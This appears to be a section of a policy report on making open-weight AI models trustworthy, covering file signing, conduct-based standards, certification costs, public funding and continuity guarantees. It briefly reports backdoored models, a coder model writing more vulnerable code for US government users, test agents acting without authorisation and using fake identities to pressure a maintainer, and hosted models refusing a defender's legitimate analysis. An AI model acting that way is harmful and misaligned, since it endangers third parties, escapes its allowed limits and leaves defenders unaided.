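Even a clean scan doesn't show who made a file, and an account name is weak evidence. Unit 42 showed in 2025 that an attacker could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model at the old address. Software that still looked for the model there would download the attacker's version. A digital signature would reveal the change. It works in four steps:

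1. The developer runs each file through a *hash function*, which turns it into a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash.
2. The developer lists every file's name and hash in one document, the *manifest*.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key that only it should have.
4. The user's software checks the signature with the developer's public key, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

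If an attacker changes one weight in the third of four files, that file's hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match. To pass both checks, the attacker would need the developer's private key.

The attacker could instead sign the altered model with their own key. The signature would be valid, so the user's software must also check that it comes from the expected developer. Whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have signed every file in the name of Open-OSS. A hub could help by checking the identities of well-known developers and warning users when a popular model has a new signer.

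Signing proves where a model file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well. The signature would be valid even if the developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned documents or deliberately planted a backdoor. If somebody later finds a backdoor, the signature can still connect it to the signer, unless the key was stolen.

A signature also stops matching when somebody legitimately changes the files. Most GGUF conversions of Qwen models, for example, come from people outside the Qwen team, and Alibaba's signature on the original weights couldn't verify them. Anyone who converts a model would have to sign the new version and record which original it came from. If they also published the exact software and settings they used, others could repeat the conversion and check that it gave the same result.

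Free tools for signing models exist, including one that the Open Source Security Foundation released in 2025 with help from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. A hub could sign files automatically for small developers. The checks need to be automatic for users too, since few people will compare long strings of characters by hand.

### Conduct or nationality

Standards for developers, hosts and hubs could define "trusted" without regard to nationality. In August, Just Security proposed standards that any model could pass, "large or small, open-weight or closed, American or foreign". They would cover jailbreaks, agent hijacking, backdoors and political alignment with a foreign adversary. Testers can measure most of these reasonably well, but existing detectors miss many backdoors.

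The article predicts that no Chinese model "would come close" to passing. That may be right for political bias and safeguards against misuse, but GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models CAISI tested. Separate results would be more useful than a single pass mark, which would hide this strength from a company that wants an agent to sort its email and doesn't care how it answers questions about Taiwan.

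A conduct test should also cover developers' accidents, which a rule based on nationality would ignore. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies disclosed this, and under a good standard, assessors would give them credit for doing so and ask what they had changed.

The best argument for considering nationality is that tests can miss deliberate sabotage. If nobody can rule out a backdoor, a power company may reasonably ask which governments could have forced the developer to plant one. The argument is strongest for hosted services, because a government can order a change to the model at any time.

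Nationality is hard to apply to derived models, however. Rakuten, a Japanese company, built its model on one of DeepSeek's. A sensible rule would therefore rely on conduct, test results and verified files for ordinary use, and also require a check of the developer's jurisdiction and the model's ancestry for work where sabotage would be especially dangerous.

### What certification would cost small developers

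The main American and European rules spare most small developers from the expensive duties. The federal bill would require annual audits only once a developer's AI spending reached $1 billion. A university that gave away a model below the EU's systemic-risk threshold would keep the open-source exemption.

Voluntary standards could still hurt small developers through their customers. Just Security proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that contains CAISI, write voluntary standards that the government could later require when it buys software. NIST's SP 800-171, for example, began as guidance on protecting sensitive information and later became a condition of defence contracts. If hospitals and public agencies began to require a certificate, a non-profit developer without one would lose them as users, even if its model was excellent.

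There is no established price for certifying an open-weight model. The nearest European estimate concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. In 2021 the Brussels think tank CEPS and its partners estimated for the European Commission that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A large company could easily afford this, but a small non-profit might have to give up an engineer. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the tech industry group CCIA, argued in December that inconsistent state rules could be especially expensive for small businesses, but gives no figures.

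Frequent releases would raise the cost of testing. If an outside test cost a hypothetical $50,000, a developer that published 12 versions a year would pay $600,000. A certifier could reduce this by testing the original model thoroughly and then checking only what changed in each later version, though it would need to repeat the important tests after any substantial training.

Basic certification could be almost free, because a developer can prove its identity, use a safe file format and sign its files with existing tools. Only more capable models, or those meant for sensitive work, would need expensive outside tests. The standard should also accept evidence that small developers can supply cheaply. Ai2, an American non-profit, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights, so outsiders can search the data for poisoned documents. If certification depended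 mainly on having a large compliance department, Ai2 could rank below a company that publishes only its weights.

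## Public support and guarantees of continued access

Ai2 can afford to publish its training data partly because donors and the American government pay for its research. A company that has to earn back what it spends may keep its next model private, and certification will not change that. Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025 but kept the later Muse Spark 1.1 closed. A government that wants a steady supply of trusted weights has to address the reasons developers stop publishing them.

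### Why a developer may stop publishing

The most obvious reason is cost, since the developer pays to train the model but any host can sell access to the published weights without sharing that cost. The Manhattan Institute expects competition between hosts to push prices towards the cost of computing, which is good for customers but leaves little for the developer. If a model cost $200 million to train and hosts charged $1.10 for every $1 they spent on computing, they would have to sell $2.2 billion worth of access to cover the training cost, even if the developer could collect the whole 10-cent margin.

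Publishing a model's weights can also draw customers away from the developer's own service. OpenAI largely avoided this with gpt-oss because its hosted models were better, but a developer whose best model is open-weight has no better model to sell. Moonshot requires large hosts of K3 to sign a separate agreement, which gives it a chance to charge them.

Rivals may also copy the model. A company that distils a hosted model needs accounts, which the developer can close, but a company with the weights can generate as many answers as it likes on its own machines. The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the features of American models, but its official title mentions only closed-source ones. A developer that published its weights might therefore get less help against copying.

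Releasing weights can also expose developers to lawsuits, because an author who has the weights can test how much of a book the model memorised without the developer's cooperation. Hosts could face lawsuits too. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. If a government applied such a rule to every open-weight model, many hosts would probably drop the less popular ones.

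| Obstacle | Policy that could reduce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Grants, public computing, prizes | The public may pay for models that few people use |
| Lost revenue | Government purchases, fees from hosts, delayed publication | A delayed model may be too old to attract users |
| Copying by rivals | Laws against large-scale distillation, cooperation between developers | Neither stops someone who already has the weights |
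| Legal exposure | Limits on liability for developers that pass tests | People whom the model harms may get no compensation |

OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which accompanied gpt-oss, describes widely adopted models as a form of "soft power". OpenAI offered the weights to governments through its programme for building AI infrastructure abroad, and it also wanted to reach customers whose data can't leave their country. These are good reasons to publish one model, but they don't oblige OpenAI to publish a successor.

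### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, wants the Commerce Department to promote American open-weight models. A draft of his Open-Source AI Leadership Act was circulating by June 2026, when Chilson (2026), of the Abundance Institute, cited it in testimony to a House committee. Evans later introduced the bill as H.R. 10152.

The bill would have the department find out what stops people from adopting American open models, work with American companies and startups, and develop policies to help them compete. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the department would also assess models from foreign adversaries. It would examine their risks to supply chains and to personal and company data, their accuracy, censorship and safeguards against misuse, and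 whether they could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

Evans' office lists no grants, computing time or guaranteed purchases among these duties. The bill might help people find American models, but as described it would not fund their training.

A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September (Dress and Whitford, 2026, *US House panel advances bills on AI, supply chains, corporate duty restrictions*). The full Energy and Commerce Committee was due to consider it next, but appears not to have voted on it by early December. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters could still try to attach it to a larger bill. Lau and colleagues report that other lawmakers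 are trying to attach chip export rules to the annual defence bill.

### Whether an American model is a safe model

The bill defines a qualified open model as one that US persons developed and made available. The definition excludes models that "covered nations", or entities they control, developed or made available. American procurement law uses that term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. As Evans' office describes it, the definition does not depend on a model's test results.

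A developer's nationality is some evidence of whether its models can be trusted. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, and several Chinese models have done badly in tests that matter to users. In Booz Allen's experiment, the vulnerability score of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the user was identified as working for the US government.

But American developers can also make unsafe models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. According to the dates in Tech Policy Press, Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 almost four weeks before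 it disclosed that the model had intruded into another company's systems. These models were closed, but publishing Muse Spark's weights would not make it safer.

The definition also doesn't specify whether an American company that fine-tunes Qwen counts as the developer of the resulting model. If it does, a backdoor in Qwen could reach users through a qualified American model. If it doesn't, some of the largest American open-weight releases of 2026 would not qualify, because they are built on Chinese models.

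Models from allied countries would not qualify either. Apertus, for example, would fail the definition even though researchers in Switzerland published its training data and code along with its weights, which lets outsiders examine it more thoroughly than nearly any American model.

The department's reports could correct some of this, but the security assessments cover only foreign adversaries' models. A hospital choosing between Qwen and an American model would learn about Qwen's weaknesses but not the American model's. If officials ran the same tests on both, the hospital could compare them, and Congress could find out how well a model's country of origin predicts its safety.

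### The Manhattan Institute's exchange

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed requiring developers to commit to publishing models. It argues that American releases are voluntary and one-off, so a company that builds on one model can't plan for the next. American developers also attach more conditions. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of the Chinese models and 29% of the American ones carry an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence.

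The proposal relies on the leading companies wanting protection from antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare explains that courts treat price fixing as illegal in itself but weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. An agreement between two developers to share details of fraudulent accounts would probably pass that test, but their lawyers can't be certain in advance. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. The uncertainty may be worse for startups, which have little time for legal reviews.

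The exchange would work like this:

1. Congress protects companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate on safety and against theft and distillation.
2. A company that wants this protection commits to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
3. Independent evaluators test each version for risk.
4. If it passes, the company publishes the weights, and hosts compete to sell access.

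A company that would rather keep all its weights private can refuse the protection and carry on under existing law.

The companies would probably argue most about the schedule. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, so if a company published each model's weights a year after it went on sale, they would be five to eight months behind the best Chinese ones, and few people would switch to them. Publishing after three months would persuade more people to switch but leave the company little time to earn back its costs. The institute accepts that a suitable model must be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to existing firms' intellectual property. It thinks such models exist, though the range may be narrow. A smaller model like gpt-oss seems more likely to qualify than an old flagship.

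Companies could also object that publishing weights encourages the copying they want help stopping. The objection is strong for a current flagship, but rivals can learn less from an older or smaller model.

The companies might also get what they want while conceding less. The Justice Department already lets companies ask whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. The Great American AI Act draft would have renewed a law that helps companies and government agencies share information about cyber threats, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Neither option covers everything the companies want, and sharing evidence of distillation might fall outside both. But each protection that Congress grants without conditions makes the institute's exchange less attractive.

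If the company kept its antitrust protection after a model failed the test, it could avoid publishing by submitting models that were bound to fail. Removing the protection immediately would put the evaluators under heavy pressure to pass the model. Congress could instead give the company a fixed period, perhaps six months, to repair the model or submit a less capable one.

The evaluators would also need money. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal year 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times CAISI's current funding. A related bill that passed the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee would establish CAISI in law but forbid it to make or enforce rules. CAISI could then test models for the exchange, but only another agency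 could withdraw a company's protection.

Customers and smaller rivals have reason to worry that companies meeting to discuss security could also agree on prices, or on how slowly to publish. Any legal protection for these meetings would have to cover only narrow subjects, such as stolen accounts and attack methods, and leave everything else to ordinary antitrust law.

### Public money for open models

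A government can avoid this bargaining by paying for models itself. The programmes below range from grants for one model to computing power for thousands of researchers.

| Programme | Money or computing promised | Models delivered |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | A federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years; a smaller pilot began in January 2024 | None of its own; it gives researchers computing and data |
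| Ai2's open models for science (US) | $152 million over five years, $75 million of it from the National Science Foundation and the rest from NVIDIA | Ai2 released OLMo 3, with up to 32 billion weights, in November 2025 |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million is EU money | Small reference models in its first year |
| Large AI Grand Challenge (EU) | €1 million and 8 million hours of computing for four companies | One winner, Tilde of Latvia, released a model with 30 billion weights in September 2025 |
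| Swiss AI Initiative | 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million hours of computing | Apertus, with 8 or 70 billion weights, in September 2025 |

The largest sum in the table is a recommendation that Congress hasn't followed. The CREATE AI Act would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The bill was introduced in March 2025 and advanced at a committee session in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). In September, ten House members asked House leaders to speed up work on it and other AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to fund the resource separately. The resource could pay for useful work on trusted models, such as trying Microsoft's backdoor scanner on much larger ones, but it does not guarantee that anyone will publish a new model.

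Apertus is a better example of money turning into a model. Its developers trained the larger version on about 15 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb used for Moonshot's imaginary successor to K3 gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a third of the computing used for the largest Chinese model as of October 2026. Apertus was roughly as good as the Llama 3 models Meta had released a year earlier. A Swiss public office that must account for a model's training data might still choose it, but a programmer looking for a coding agent would almost certainly choose something else. Swisscom, the national telephone company, offers Apertus as a hosted service.

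Releasing a public model doesn't guarantee that people will use it. All language models from European developers combined, including private companies such as France's Mistral, have far fewer downloads than Qwen alone. Tilde's model, which focuses on smaller European languages, could be valuable in Latvia without narrowing that gap much. However, a weak public model will draw few people away from unverified ones.

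Repeated funding matters because models become outdated quickly. In 2022 hundreds of researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. It was among the largest open-weight models at the time, but no similarly ambitious successor followed, and users soon had better options. A programme that spends its whole budget on one model may no longer protect users two years later, even if it delivers the model on time.

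Public computing can lower the cost of each new attempt to train a model. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. The fund is far bigger than any European budget for open models, but it pays for buildings and chips. A company could use the data centres to train a closed model unless the government made publishing the model a condition of cheap access.

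Government purchasing has so far done little for the supply of open weights. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's access to their hosted models for $1. The following month the government approved Meta's Llama for agency use, but Llama is free, so approval brought Meta no licence income. An agency could pay an open-weight developer for support or for adapting a model to the agency's work. It could also promise, say, $50 million for the first open-weight model that passes published security tests and handles medical records accurately. The public would then pay only for a finished model, although small developers might struggle to borrow the money to train one.

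### Continuity for users of hosted models

Funding open-weight models doesn't protect people who depend on a closed model, because its operator can withdraw it. Four kinds of guarantee could make a withdrawal less disruptive.

| Guarantee | What exists | What happens when a model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before withdrawal | Developers' policies and contracts | The developer needs an emergency exception |
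| Moving between hosts | EU law on cloud services; open-weight models with several hosts | A suspended closed model stops on every host, but an open-weight one may not |
| Emergency access for defenders | Developers' own programmes; a provision in an American draft bill | The developer moves defenders to a safer version |
| Deposit of retired weights | Voluntary promises | The custodian keeps the weights sealed |

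#### Notice

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which gives businesses some time to test a replacement. Users of consumer apps may get less notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, then restored it for paying customers after many users complained.

A notice period suits routine retirements, but any legal minimum needs an exception for urgent safety problems. Without one, a developer could be forced to keep running a model that was leaking customers' passwords. To stop developers from abusing the exception, a regulator could require them to explain any suspension made under it within a few days.

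No contract can override a government order such as the one that took Fable 5 offline. A House bill would give officials wider power to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Promising customers a fallback would therefore serve them better than promising that one model will always be available. A host could agree to keep an older version ready, much as Anthropic's other models stayed available in June. The fallback would fail only if the older version had the same fault or fell under the same order.

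#### Portability

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers and take their data with them. Providers can't demand more than two months' notice. A business could use this right to recover its stored prompts and records from a hosted AI service, but the law doesn't require the developer to hand over the model's weights. A business that had paid to fine-tune a closed model would usually have to repeat the fine-tuning on another model.

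Separate EU rules require banks to have exit plans for technology that supports their critical functions. A bank that uses a hosted model to screen payments for fraud should therefore know what it will use if the model becomes unavailable. Many other businesses could make similar plans without waiting for a law.

Open weights offer the strongest portability, because a customer can move the same model to another host or run it privately. Moving a closed model to another cloud company protects the customer if the first one fails, but not if the developer withdraws the model. However, the developer of an open-weight model can only warn other hosts about a fault. A provider standard could require those hosts to act on the warning.

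#### Defenders in an emergency

Hugging Face needed a substitute within hours when hosted models refused to help it analyse the July break-in. Anthropic gives some defenders access to models with strong hacking skills through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI does the same for a small group of approved testers, but both companies choose who takes part and can end their access.

The Great American AI Act draft went further for certain open-source developers. It would have required AI companies to give them access to advanced models that can find and fix flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The contents list of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes these developers as maintainers of "designated critical" software. Access would help them fix flaws before an attack, but a hospital under attack probably wouldn't qualify.

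A broader scheme would have to vet defenders beforehand, because attackers can pose as security testers, as GTG-1002 did. A hospital's security team could register, prove its identity and receive an account on which the model refuses fewer requests, for use on the hospital's own systems. The host would keep logs and could suspend the account. If the model became unsafe, the host could move the team to an older one. A tested open-weight model on the hospital's own machines would be a second fallback.

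#### Retired weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. The promise preserves the option of bringing a model back, but it gives customers no right to use one. Some developers go further by publishing the weights of models they have already replaced, as xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025.

A customer and supplier of business software can deposit the source code with a third party, which hands it over to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Governments or large customers could propose the same arrangement for model weights, though no law appears to require it. The custodian might give the weights to a new host rather than to the public, so that a hospital, for example, could keep using a model it had spent a year testing.

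Publishing a model's weights becomes less risky as the model ages. If a developer retired a model 18 months after releasing it, and open-weight models still trailed by four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched it 11 to 14 months before it was retired. But an old model might still be unusually good at biology, even if open-weight models had matched its general ability. The custodian would need to commission tests of fine-tuned copies before publishing anything, and keep the weights sealed if the developer had withdrawn the model because it was dangerous. It would also need very good security, since thieves could steal several companies' models from one place.
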